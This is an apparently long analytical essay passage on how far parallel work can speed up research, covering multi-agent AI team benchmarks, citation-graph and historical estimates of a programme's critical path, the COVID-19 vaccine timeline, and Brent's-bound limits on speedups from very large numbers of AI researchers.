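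A speedup of 4.5 is low for a team of up to 100. If the orchestrator had started every ready task at once and the team had done the same work as the single agent, Brent's bound would put the average parallelism at no more than 4.7, so a much larger team would be hardly any faster. Neither condition is likely to hold, because waiting for whole groups to finish leaves ready tasks unstarted and the team probably did more work in total. A better-organised team might therefore be considerably faster.

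Using the team also raised accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, from 60.6% to 78.4%. Each subagent could take up to 100 steps of its own, so some of this improvement may come from extra work.

### Training a team without rewarding speed

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the orchestrator and the subagents together and rewarded only correct final answers. A team can succeed despite a misleading report or fail despite a useful one, so a separate model labelled each report helpful, neutral or harmful during training. Helpful reports were never penalised when the team's answer was wrong, and harmful reports were never rewarded when it was right.

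They compared this method with three others on BrowseComp, using the same starting model, Ling-3-Flash. They report critical steps per question and an "idealised speedup", which is the total number of steps divided by the number of critical steps. The last column of the table is the product of these two averages, so it is approximate.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps | Idealised speedup | Total steps |
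|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 | 545 |
| Then reinforcement learning for the orchestrator | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 | 599 |
| Then for both, with shared credit | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 | 449 |
| Then for both, with credit by report | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 | 418 |

The new method reduced critical steps by 39% compared with supervised training. Roughly half of this reduction came from doing less work, since total steps fell by 23%, and the rest came from more overlap between steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduced the need for corrective searches, though they didn't measure this directly.

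Training only the orchestrator raised the idealised speedup from 1.35 to 1.42, but the critical path became longer and accuracy fell. As with ThreadWeaver's redundant threads, extra work can make a slower system look more parallel. Ling-3-Flash had an idealised speedup of 1.69 before any of this training, but was slightly less accurate with a team (58%) than alone (59%).

The other models that Wu and colleagues tested with the same software had idealised speedups between 1.39 and 1.67. These figures are not directly comparable with Kimi K2.5's 3 to 4.5, because Wu and colleagues compared a team's run with the same steps done one at a time, whereas Moonshot compared a team with a separate single agent. The tasks also differ in that answering a BrowseComp question often means following clues one after another, while the entries in a WideSearch table can mostly be looked up in any order.

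### More agents at once, but less time saved

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading files, finding the cause of a software failure and writing long surveys. The orchestrators could not use the tools themselves, and all chose subagents from the same six smaller models.

Gao and colleagues measured the average number of subagents running at once, counting only the time when at least one was running. They also measured the time gain, which is the combined duration of all model and tool calls divided by the actual duration of the run. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had at least as large a time gain with slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash ran only a moderate number and had the largest time gain.

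The two measures can differ widely because one excludes the time when the orchestrator works alone. Suppose an orchestrator spends 90 minutes planning and merging, and ten subagents run in parallel for ten minutes in between. The average number of subagents is ten, but the calls total 190 minutes in a 100-minute run, so the speedup is only 1.9. Gao and colleagues attribute the differences between models to unnecessary waiting and repeated work. The orchestrators scored lower on merging results than on dividing or assigning tasks when another model graded them. Merging is also on the critical path, so a slow merge delays the answer however many subagents there are.

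Repeated work also raises the time gain, so a team with a high gain may not have finished sooner than a good single agent would have.

SwarmBench also tests whether teams do better only because they spend more. A team with Claude Haiku 4.5 as orchestrator scored 40.5 on long-text writing, while a single Haiku agent scored 26.2. Letting the single agent keep revising until it had spent as much as the team raised its score to 31.3, so extra spending accounted for about a third of the difference. The team also scored higher at equal cost on two of the three other kinds of task tested, but not on finding the causes of software failures.

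### Tasks that divide well and tasks that form chains

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computation. The agents in a team worked independently, reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or combined the last two.

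On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, a team whose agents talked among themselves scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game, where each move has to fit the ones before it, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

The span explains why teams can't help much with a chain, but not why they do so much worse than one agent, since the extra agents could in principle stay idle. In these experiments, the agents shared a fixed budget of computation, so each had less for its own reasoning, and they used some of it on messages. Giving every agent a full budget might avoid much of this loss. Kim and colleagues measured scores, not finishing times, so their results don't show how much faster a team would be.

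Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold doesn't seem to apply generally. In Wu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 67.4% of BrowseComp questions correctly alone and 75.3% with a team on the same budget. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicts the best design for 87% of new combinations.

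A coordinator helps partly by checking the agents' work. Kim and colleagues measured error amplification of 17.2 times when agents worked independently and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their results. The checks lengthen the critical path, but they can prevent a longer delay if an error would otherwise go unnoticed until much later.

Dividing a task can help even when nothing runs in parallel. Gao and colleagues compared their team of agents with AOrchestra, which also creates subagents but runs them one after another. Both used GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator.

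| Task | One subagent at a time | Parallel subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding many documents | 36.0 | 48.8 |
| Finding the cause of a failure | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| Writing a long text | 43.6 | 48.2 |
| Filling in a table from the web | 38.6 | 38.7 |

On two of the four tasks, the scores are almost the same. The systems differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of parallelism. But it suggests that some of the improvement credited to parallel teams comes from giving each part of a task to an agent with a clean context and a narrow goal, which a single worker can also do, though more slowly.

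### Two large programs

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler in a shared codebase without active supervision. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust and can compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

Early on, the agents could work on different failing tests. The kernel was harder to divide, because it is one very large program and a single fault can stop it from working. All the agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one. The remedy was to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the new compiler must have mishandled one of the selected files. With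 different selections, the agents could look for different faults at the same time.

This changed the dependency graph but not the goal. Before, nobody could find the second fault until the first was fixed. But the method needed a compiler that already worked as a reference, and researchers building something new often have no such reference.

If the agents shared the sessions evenly, each ran about 125 in succession. A single agent would not necessarily have needed all 2,000, because some sessions went into duplicate fixes. The project had no single-agent run for comparison, so its speedup can't be calculated.

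Translating an existing program should be easier to divide than writing a new one, because the old code specifies what each part has to do. The code plays the same role as the lemma statements that let mathematicians prove several lemmas at once. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines, so the average pace was nearly 49,000 lines a day. Again, there is no single-agent run to compare with.

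### A team of agents in physics

*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research project in which agents had no orchestrator or assigned roles. They posted ideas and results on a shared message board and chose their own next steps. They were looking for ways to enlarge the energy gap that protects an exotic state of electrons. The state normally survives only at very low temperatures, and a larger gap makes it more robust.

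The agents could adjust 756 numbers in a mathematical description of the electrons' waves, some controlling amplitude and others phase. A program calculated the gap for each proposal on several small simulated systems and rejected proposals that destroyed the state. A proposal's score was its smallest improvement over the starting design on any of these systems.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues traced the best design from a team of 18 agents back through five steps:

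| Agent | Step | Gap relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| j | Added three amplitude terms | 1.3 |
| b | Restricted the phase terms to one class | 2.4 |
| a | Combined classes of terms found by six agents in one automated search | 2.9 |
| a | Pushed the search to the limits of the permitted range | 8.1 |
| a | Refined the result | 10.56 |

Three agents carried out these steps, but they used ideas from others. Agent b had noticed that certain phase terms raised the gap only when two directions were perpendicular. Agents j, i and p worked out why, and agents o, m and l tested the rule and found exceptions. Agent b then applied the rule to the team's best design so far. The second row of the table therefore depends on its own chain of observation, explanation, testing and use, and the full dependency graph is deeper than five steps.

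Six agents working alone on the same starting design improved the gap by factors of 1.1 to 3.2, while the best team reached 10.8. On another starting design, the best team reached 16.3. Three of the six agents working alone found no acceptable design there, and the others reached 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5.

Sharing results seems to have mattered more than having many ideas. In the first two hours, the team of 18 agents tried 38 distinct strategies, about two per agent, while two isolated agents tried six between them, or three per agent. Large gains required changing amplitude and phase together, and different agents had found the useful amplitude terms and the useful phase terms. The team changed both in 45% of its proposals, compared with fewer than 1% for the isolated agents.

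Each agent in the team used fewer tokens and calculations than an isolated agent, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger token budget doesn't explain the team's advantage. But the 18 agents together may still have used far more than one isolated agent. A fairer test would give one agent the whole team's budget, or compare the team with the best of 18 isolated agents.

The experiment also doesn't yield a speedup figure, because none of the isolated agents on the first design reached the team's result. A lone agent might have needed ten times as long or never thought of combining the terms. A single agent made the last three steps, which raised the gap from 2.4 to 10.56. This suggests one agent could have made most of the improvement if it had known which terms to combine.

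### Many problems at once and one problem faster

A large team can solve more problems per month without solving any one of them sooner. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If the problems are independent and take equally long, the collection's average parallelism is about 4,000. That number would be the same whether each problem took an hour or a year, so it doesn't measure how much faster a team could solve one problem.

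In Nie and colleagues' experiment, ten provers were 4.2 times as fast as one. This is better evidence on that question because both runs had to prove the same theorem. Repeating the experiment with 100 provers and a harder theorem would show whether the speedup keeps rising.

Even agents that never communicate can solve one problem faster by making separate attempts, if success depends on luck. Suppose a proof takes ten hours to write out once an agent has the key idea, and an agent has the same chance of finding the idea in every hour of searching. If the search takes 90 hours on average, one agent needs 100 hours. With k agents, the average time until the first finishes is

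10 + 90/k hours

Nine agents need 20 hours on average, and adding more agents can't reduce the time below ten hours. Together, the nine agents do 180 hours of work, 80 more than one agent would. Independent attempts help much less if the idea itself depends on a long chain of intermediate results, because every agent has to work through the whole chain. Agents that share results, as the physics team did, can each start from the furthest point that any of them has reached.

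## Estimating the span of a research programme

Researchers rarely write down a dependency graph, but citations, published trial dates and histories of inventions each contain part of one. No single ordinary record shows which results the work needed, which of them had to wait for others, and how long each took. Citations are the easiest to collect, but they give only an order and some publication dates.

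### Chains of citations

A citation graph has an arrow from each paper to every paper that cites it. Authors can cite only what already exists, so the graph has almost no loops, and a computer can find its longest path with the procedure used for the eight-task project.

Evans, Calmon and Vasiliauskaite (2019) argue in *The Longest Path in the Price Model* that the longest citation path between two papers matters more than the shortest. They cite an early paper by Derek Price directly, so the shortest path to it has one step. But they reread it only to check one detail, and most of what they knew of its contents came from later works.

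Many citations add no information about the order of the papers. Suppose paper C cites A and B, and B also cites A. C comes after B, and B after A, so C's citation of A is redundant. *CitNetExplorer* (2014), which describes a program for drawing citation networks, calls such citations non-essential. Deleting all of them is called transitive reduction.

In *Transitive reduction of citation networks*, Clough, Gollings and colleagues (2013) applied transitive reduction to 27,383 papers in theoretical high-energy physics from 1992 to 2003. The number of citations fell by 82%, from 351,237 to 62,257. One paper went from 1,641 citations to three, because every other paper that cited it was also linked to it indirectly through one of those three. Among US patents, the reduction removed only about 15% of citations. Clough and colleagues attributed the difference to patent law, under which an inventor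 needs to cite only one earlier patent to show that an idea already existed.

Transitive reduction makes the graph easier to read but never changes the length of the longest path. It removes a citation only if a longer route connects the same two papers, so the longest path never includes a removed citation. If unneeded citations make the longest path too long, the reduction won't shorten it.

Courtesy citations may be common. Clough and colleagues cite an analysis of copied misprints suggesting that about 78% of citations are to papers the citing authors haven't read. Their reduction deletes a similar share of citations, 82%, which they see as strong evidence that the surviving citations are mostly to papers the authors did read. That seems too strong, because the reduction also deletes citations to papers that authors used heavily. If C uses a method from A and cites B only out of courtesy,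 and B also cites A, the reduction deletes C's citation of A but keeps its citation of B. *Time and Citation Networks* (2015) treats the reduced network as a lower bound on the route that important information took, but a surviving courtesy citation can make that route too long.

Citations also leave out real dependencies. Researchers rely on instruments, software and textbook knowledge that they often don't cite, and they learn from conversations.

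A further problem is that the longest path tends to grow with the number of papers, even if no paper depends on any other. In Price's model of a citation network, each new paper cites a fixed number of earlier ones. Some are chosen at random, and others with probability proportional to the number of citations they already have. Evans and colleagues traced a path from a paper to its most recent reference, then to that paper's most recent reference, and so on. They proved that the length of this path grows with the logarithm of the number of papers. If each paper has three random references, the path gains about seven steps each time the literature grows tenfold. The longest path is at least as long, and in simulations with up to 100 million papers it also grew logarithmically, but faster.

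A long citation path in a large field may therefore mean very little. It would be more informative to compare the path with those in randomised networks that have the same number of papers, the same dates and the same number of references per paper.

Main path analysis, which Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced in 1989 with a study of the development of DNA theory, identifies the citations that connect the most work. In one common version, a program counts how many routes from the oldest papers to the newest pass through each citation, then selects the route with the highest total. This method finds results that many later lines of work have in common, but it ignores how long they took, so the main path need not be the critical path. In the eight-task project, three of the four routes from A to H use the arrow from E to F, so the main path includes that arrow. If G took 20 days,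 the critical path would be A-G-H, but the main path would still go through E and F.

Getting closer to the real dependencies requires reading the papers. *Time and Citation Networks* called this analysis expensive, whether done by hand or automatically, but language models have since made it much cheaper. For each citation, one could use a model to judge whether the authors could have done their work without the cited result. The authors would have to check a sample of these judgements, because they often don't explain in their papers how much they relied on a source.

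### The distance from science to patents

In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured citation distances between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. A patent that cites an article directly is at distance one. If it cites another patent that cites the article, the distance is two. They found that 80% of the articles with at least one citation lead forward to a patent, and 61% of patents lead back to an article. The distance is typically between two and four.

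We can infer little about span from these small numbers, because Ahmadpoor and Jones measured the shortest path. A patent at distance two may rest on an article that needed fifty earlier results, one after another. The distance isn't a lower limit on depth either, since some of the citations may be unnecessary. Their study is more useful for deciding what to include in a graph. Most of the science connected to patents is connected through intermediate work, so a graph containing only the articles an inventor cites would miss much of the chain.

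### Tracing innovations backwards

Historians can use interviews and documents as well as citations. The best-known attempt is TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), a 1968 study for the US National Science Foundation. It traced five innovations back through their key research events, some of which dated from the 1850s. The innovations were the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites for computer memory, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules to study them.

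About 70% of the events were "non-mission" research, which scientists did without an application in mind. These events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

The span may be shorter than these 20 to 30 years or more, because the elapsed time can include avoidable gaps. Suppose a discovery took from 1900 to 1902, and the next step took from 1930 to 1932. The history lasts 32 years, but the chain contains four years of work. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the gap was avoidable. If nobody had thought of the second step earlier, a large staff that tried every promising use of each discovery might have avoided most of the gap. But if the second step needed an instrument that another field invented in 1929, the gap was unavoidable and the graph is missing an arrow for that dependency.

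The choice of events also affects the result. Project Hindsight, an earlier study for the US Department of Defense, looked back only 20 years from each weapon system and found that basic science had contributed very few events. TRACES, which was done for the National Science Foundation, had no such limit and found that most events came from basic science. Each result suited its sponsor, since the Foundation pays for basic research and the Department of Defense wants usable technology.

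Critics of Hindsight also object that it gave every event equal weight. Its few events from basic science included the creation of the transistor, which counted for no more than a minor improvement did. Equal weights are even less suitable for estimating span, because one event may have taken a month and another ten years.

TRACES also has a selection problem. All five innovations succeeded, and the investigators knew the outcomes, so they had little reason to record failed approaches, even though people may have spent years on them before trying something else. A sample of programmes chosen by starting date, including those that failed, would give a better estimate of how much time failed approaches add.

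### Waiting time in the COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines have an unusually well-dated history. The table follows Moderna's vaccine through 2020.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome was available |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists in China share the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 27 |
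| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 29 May | Second phase of trials begins | 139 |
| 27 July | Third phase begins, with about 30,000 volunteers | 198 |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorisation | 324 |
| 18 December | US regulator authorises the vaccine | 342 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. The design was quick because researchers had spent years learning how to deliver mRNA and how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape. If the graph started with that research, scientific thinking would take up much more of the critical path.

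Moderna and the US government shortened the rest by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. Animal tests continued while the first volunteers received doses. The second phase began before the first was complete. Manufacturing for general use began before the third phase had shown that the vaccine worked, and on 11 August the government agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Making doses this early was speculative in both the computing and the financial sense, because a failed trial would have made them worthless, but it did not put volunteers at greater risk.

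The third phase was harder to compress. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the regulator wanted at least half of them observed for two months after the second. Even if all 30,000 had received their first dose on 27 July, meeting that requirement would have taken about 89 days. The application came 126 days after the phase began, so faster recruitment could have saved at most about five weeks.

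More volunteers could have shortened part of Moderna's vaccine trial. The final analysis needed enough infections to compare the vaccine with a placebo, and it included 196. With twice as many volunteers, those infections would have occurred in roughly half the time, but each person would still have waited 28 days between doses. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have removed the wait for natural infections, but not the wait between doses.

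The two months of observation were a safety requirement, like some of the arrows in Kelley and Walker's graphs. Regulators could have accepted a shorter period, but they would have known less about side effects. An estimate of the span should therefore include the standard of evidence it is based on.

Manufacture also contains both kinds of time. Several factories can make doses at once, so most of the production is work that a larger industry could share. But each new factory must go through construction, installation and quality tests in sequence before it can release a dose. Starting that sequence early kept most of it from delaying the first vaccinations, but supplying the rest of the world took much longer.

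### Where delay moves when thinking gets faster

Scientists who use AI report that ideas arrive faster than anyone can test them, much as in the vaccine timeline. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 active scientists in the US and the UK, part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

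Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists who had a net time saving from AI saved an average of nearly seven hours a week. The average for all 637 scientists may be lower. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that time checking what the AI produced.

Fields differ in how much of this delay they can avoid. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that experiments or data collection were the main constraint for nearly a quarter of the scientists, and for closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Codreanu pointed out to Gamble that computational fields can test an idea entirely on a computer. In other fields, checking a prediction may require doing the experiment.

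A backlog can grow even when the span is short. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI supplies twenty. After a year, 120 are waiting. A new idea then has to wait another year if the laboratory tests hypotheses in order of arrival, but the important ones hardly wait if it first tests whichever hypothesis the next step depends on. A second such laboratory would stop the backlog from growing. Most of this delay therefore comes from having too few laboratories or testing in a poor order, rather than from the length of the longest chain.

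The duration of each experiment affects the span. If every round of a project takes ten days of thinking and a 30-day experiment, making the thinking ten times faster cuts a round from 40 days to 31. More laboratories would not shorten the project further unless they allowed one round to replace several. The survey doesn't show which kind of delay was more common.

It also has weaknesses as a measure of where time goes. Scientists joined through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall notes, and the answers about bottlenecks rely on memory. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. If AI mostly adds poor ideas, the backlog can grow without delaying any discovery, though Codreanu suspects that many of the ideas are worth testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats validation as the new bottleneck, but it draws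 on the informed opinions of ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, not on measurements.

### A procedure for a new programme

An estimate for a programme that hasn't started has to rely on experts. The simplest approach is to ask them about the total time, as a recent OpenAI survey did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 250 respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and nearly all expected AI to bring it forward. A question about the total doesn't show which steps would get faster. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), the study behind the survey, warns that faster progress on some tasks may have little effect if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Asking about each task separately would show whether the experts had allowed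 for this.

The organisers should begin with a goal specific enough for outsiders to tell whether a team has reached it. Several experts then work backwards, each listing the results the goal depends on, then the results those depend on, and so on. They should work separately at first, so that one confident person doesn't determine everyone's graph. If two approaches could lead to the same result, they should list both.

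For each task, the organisers can ask, "If you had all the people and equipment you wanted, what would still stop you from starting tomorrow?" An answer such as "we don't know which material to test" describes a dependency. "The only technician is busy" describes a staff shortage, which doesn't belong in the graph. Experts should then estimate how long the task would take with as many people as could usefully share it, and identify any part that nobody can speed up, such as the growth of a crystal.

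A hypothetical programme to develop a battery material might produce these answers:

| Task | Waits for | Low (months) | Middle (months) | High (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate material | nothing | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Make a kilogram of it | candidate | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Build test cells | kilogram | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Test durability | test cells | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Design a factory process | kilogram | 6 | 9 | 18 |

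With the middle durations, the longest chain goes through the durability test and takes 24 months. Designing the factory process has five months of slack. If every task took its high duration, the chain through the factory process would be longer, at 44 months against 42.

The low and high figures should have a fixed meaning, such as a one-in-ten chance that the task takes less time than the low figure and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than the high one. A computer can then draw a duration for each task thousands of times and find the longest chain in each draw. This gives a range for the span and avoids the bias towards early dates that arises where branches merge. Delays with a common cause should appear together in the draws. If experts disagree about the arrows, it is better to run each expert's graph separately, because an average of two graphs may describe a programme that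 nobody thinks possible.

The 24-month estimate also depends on the first material working. Suppose half of all materials fail the durability test, and after each failure the team needs another 18 months to make a new version, build cells and test again. The average span is then 42 months if the team tests one version at a time. If it can test ten different versions at once, the average is only slightly over 24 months provided they fail independently, but testing ten may be no better than testing one if they share a flaw. The experts therefore need to estimate how likely each task is to fail, how much work the team would have to repeat after a failure, and whether several attempts would fail for the same reason.

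Some tasks will be missing from every expert's list. In Nie and colleagues' formalisation project, the full source material was nearly three times as long as the initial plan suggested. Many of the additional results may have been off the critical path, so the span may have grown by less. To make a useful allowance for missing tasks, someone would have to compare the longest chain in the first plan with the longest chain in the finished work, over many programmes in similar fields.

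The organisers can also test the whole procedure on finished programmes. The experts would estimate the span using only documents from before the programme started, without knowing the outcome, which works best for programmes they don't remember. The organisers would then compare the estimates with the order and durations of the work in the programme's records. This comparison is imperfect because the observed chain is only an upper estimate of the span.

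By the span law, an estimate of a programme's span is clearly wrong if its lower end is longer than the programme actually took. In early March 2020, the US government scientist Anthony Fauci expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take a year to 18 months. Moderna's was authorised nine and a half months later. Fauci was forecasting a date, not the least possible time, but anyone who had used his forecast as a lower limit would have been wrong.

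No published study appears to have carried out this whole procedure for a research programme and tested it on finished programmes. PERT came closest, since its planners asked the people developing the Polaris missile for the dependencies between tasks and a range of durations for each. But they asked how long each task would take with its planned resources, not how quickly an unlimited staff could finish it. The estimates also came from the people responsible for each task, who may have had reasons to make them look good.

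## What the bounds imply for very large numbers of AI researchers

A company that automates research could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones, and each could think faster than a person. Extra researchers can share the work, but the project still takes at least as long as its span. Faster researchers also shorten the span, except for the time spent waiting for a computation or for something in the physical world.

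### Number, speed and waiting

Suppose a research programme involves 10,000 researcher-days of work, and its critical path contains 300 days of thinking and 100 days of waiting. The table uses the simple form of Brent's bound, T₁/P + T∞, because the tighter form assumes that somebody is always working, and everyone may be idle during a wait.

| Researchers | Thinking speed | Span (days) | Upper bound (days) |
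|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | normal | 400 | 500 |
| 10,000 | normal | 400 | 401 |
| 1,000,000 | normal | 400 | 400.01 |
| 100 | 50 times normal | 106 | 108 |
| 10,000 | 50 times normal | 106 | 106.02 |

Increasing the staff from 100 to 10,000 saves at most 100 days. Making the original 100 researchers 50 times faster cuts the thinking on the critical path from 300 days to six. The other 100 days on the path stay the same, and the rest of the work adds at most two days, so they finish within 108 days. Forecasters sometimes multiply speed by headcount to get a number of "equivalent" researchers. By that count, 100 fast researchers equal 5,000 ordinary ones, but 5,000 ordinary ones would still need at least 400 days.

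The figure of 108 days assumes that the same path stays critical. Another path might have 20 days of thinking and 180 days of waiting. At normal speed it takes 200 days and has slack. When thinking is 50 times faster, it takes 180.4 days and becomes the critical path. As thinking gets faster still, the programme's length approaches the longest total wait on any path.

This helps answer a question that *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) treats as a crucial yardstick. If AI could do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress at the old pace would those fields make each year? Unless AI also finds ways to shorten the waits, the answer is at most ten if waiting takes up a tenth of the critical path, and at most four if it takes up a quarter, as in the invented programme.

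Some waits are easier to shorten than others. According to *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, ethics approvals, data agreements between universities and access to protected genomic data all take many months, and revisions after peer review can take years. Much of that time is spent waiting for other people to start or finish thinking, so institutions could reduce it by changing their rules or using AI themselves, but they can't shorten the time a crystal takes to grow in the same way.

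Researchers may wait for a computation because the chips are busy, and then more chips would help. They may also wait because each step depends on earlier ones, as in training, and then they need faster chips or another method. A limited supply of chips also sets a minimum time for the experiments, similar to the work law. If the programme needs 4,000 days of computing on one cluster and the company has 20 clusters, the experiments take at least 200 days, regardless of how many researchers plan them or how fast they think.

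### A slow company, a normal one and an automated one

A 2025 thought experiment compares three companies with the same total computing power to estimate the combined effect of having more researchers and faster ones. The normal company resembles a future leading AI developer. The slow company has a fifth as many staff, none better than the normal company's median employee, and a fiftieth of the time. The automated company has 50 times the normal company's staff and 50 times its time, and all its researchers are world-class. It represents 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person.

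The slow company would presumably make much less progress than the normal one. The thought experiment's author guesses that the normal company could match it in a tenth of the time or less. The gap between the normal company and the automated one is about as large, so automation should also speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. The author's best guess is about 20-fold. People who accept the first gap but doubt the second have to explain why the returns to speed should run out near human speed. A species that thought 50 times more slowly than we do could use the same reasoning to doubt that thinking at our speed would help much.

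One objection is that the slow company would fail because its methods suit a company with more time. With only a week, it couldn't even complete an ordinary pretraining run. A company that had always worked under such limits would have made training much more parallel and automated more of its experiments. It would probably still be slower, but nobody knows by how much.

Another objection is that a thousand research groups working at once might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The critic who raised this objection considered a tenfold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one. Others suspect that computing power would become the bottleneck, because companies have settled on a balance between staff and chips. The author replied that the computing power used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without research stalling. But that growth was gradual, so researchers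 had time to adapt.

In the same discussion, a commenter suggested using toy dependency graphs to see how the width and depth of a technology tree affect the speedup, since people were mostly trading intuitions. The author doubted that such models would add much. A toy graph can test the symmetry argument, but it can't establish the true speedup, because we choose its width and depth. The next table applies the three companies' staff ratios and speeds to the invented programme, leaving out differences in ability.

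| Company | Researchers | Speed | Upper bound (days) | Share of the critical path spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 1/50 | 40,100 | 0.7% |
| Normal | 100 | 1 | 500 | 25% |
| Automated | 5,000 | 50 | 106 | 94% |

By these bounds, the slow company takes 80 times as long as the normal one, but the automated company is only 4.7 times as fast. The two effects differ in size because waiting is a negligible share of the slow company's time but most of the automated company's. A company can therefore tell which position it is in by measuring how much of its own critical path is waiting. In this example, the automated company could be 20 times as fast only if waiting made up no more than about 4% of the normal company's critical path, or 10 times as fast if it made up no more than about 11%.

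### A penalty exponent and a ceiling

Economists usually model the diminishing returns to parallel work with a power law, in which N times as many researchers make progress N^λ times as fast. The exponent λ is called the parallelization penalty, and a lower value means a harsher penalty. The thought experiment's author chose 0.4 as roughly the harshest value in use, probably from studies of software engineering. At 0.4, 50 times as many workers make progress 50^0.4, or about 4.8, times as fast. This calculation was part of the reply to the objection about duplicate insights, since even with that penalty on extra workers, the automated company would still have its 50-fold advantage in speed.

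Even a harsh power law has no ceiling, whereas a fixed graph does. Starting from 100 researchers who need 500 days, the two give very different forecasts for a larger staff:

| Researchers | Fixed graph, upper bound (days) | Power law with exponent 0.4 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 410 | 199 |
| 10,000 | 401 | 79 |
| 1,000,000 | 400.01 | 12.6 |

The power law lets a million researchers finish in less than a twentieth of the time that the graph requires. Yet measurements on small teams might not reveal the difference. If a team finishes in T₁/P + T∞, the local exponent, which is the percentage gain in speed from 1% more researchers, is

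(T₁/P) / (T₁/P + T∞)

For the invented programme, the exponent is 0.71 with 10 researchers, 0.40 with about 37, 0.2 with 100 and 0.0025 with 10,000. Someone who studied teams of about 37 people would find an exponent of 0.4. If they applied it to a million researchers, they would predict far faster progress than the graph allows.

A power law may describe a whole field better than it describes one programme, because new researchers can start other programmes. Starting other programmes helps less when each one needs the result of the one before, as successive generations of AI models do.

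*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests something in between. If a growing population of AI researchers takes the most parallelizable tasks first, the remaining tasks divide less well, so the penalty gets harsher as the population grows. Using a constant exponent, the paper calculates that a decade of fast growth in AI research effort could bring more than 300 years of technological progress at the usual pace. The figure would be lower if the exponent fell during that decade.

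### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, has built a growth model that limits how fast technology can advance, however many researchers there are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that standard models allow diminishing returns but still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast at any moment.

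No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Unlimited chips wouldn't let an AI company try every possible setting of a model's parameters at once either. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

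Trammell therefore adds parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. Effective research input is then the smaller of the raw research input and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. Better tools raise this limit, but it is finite at any given time.

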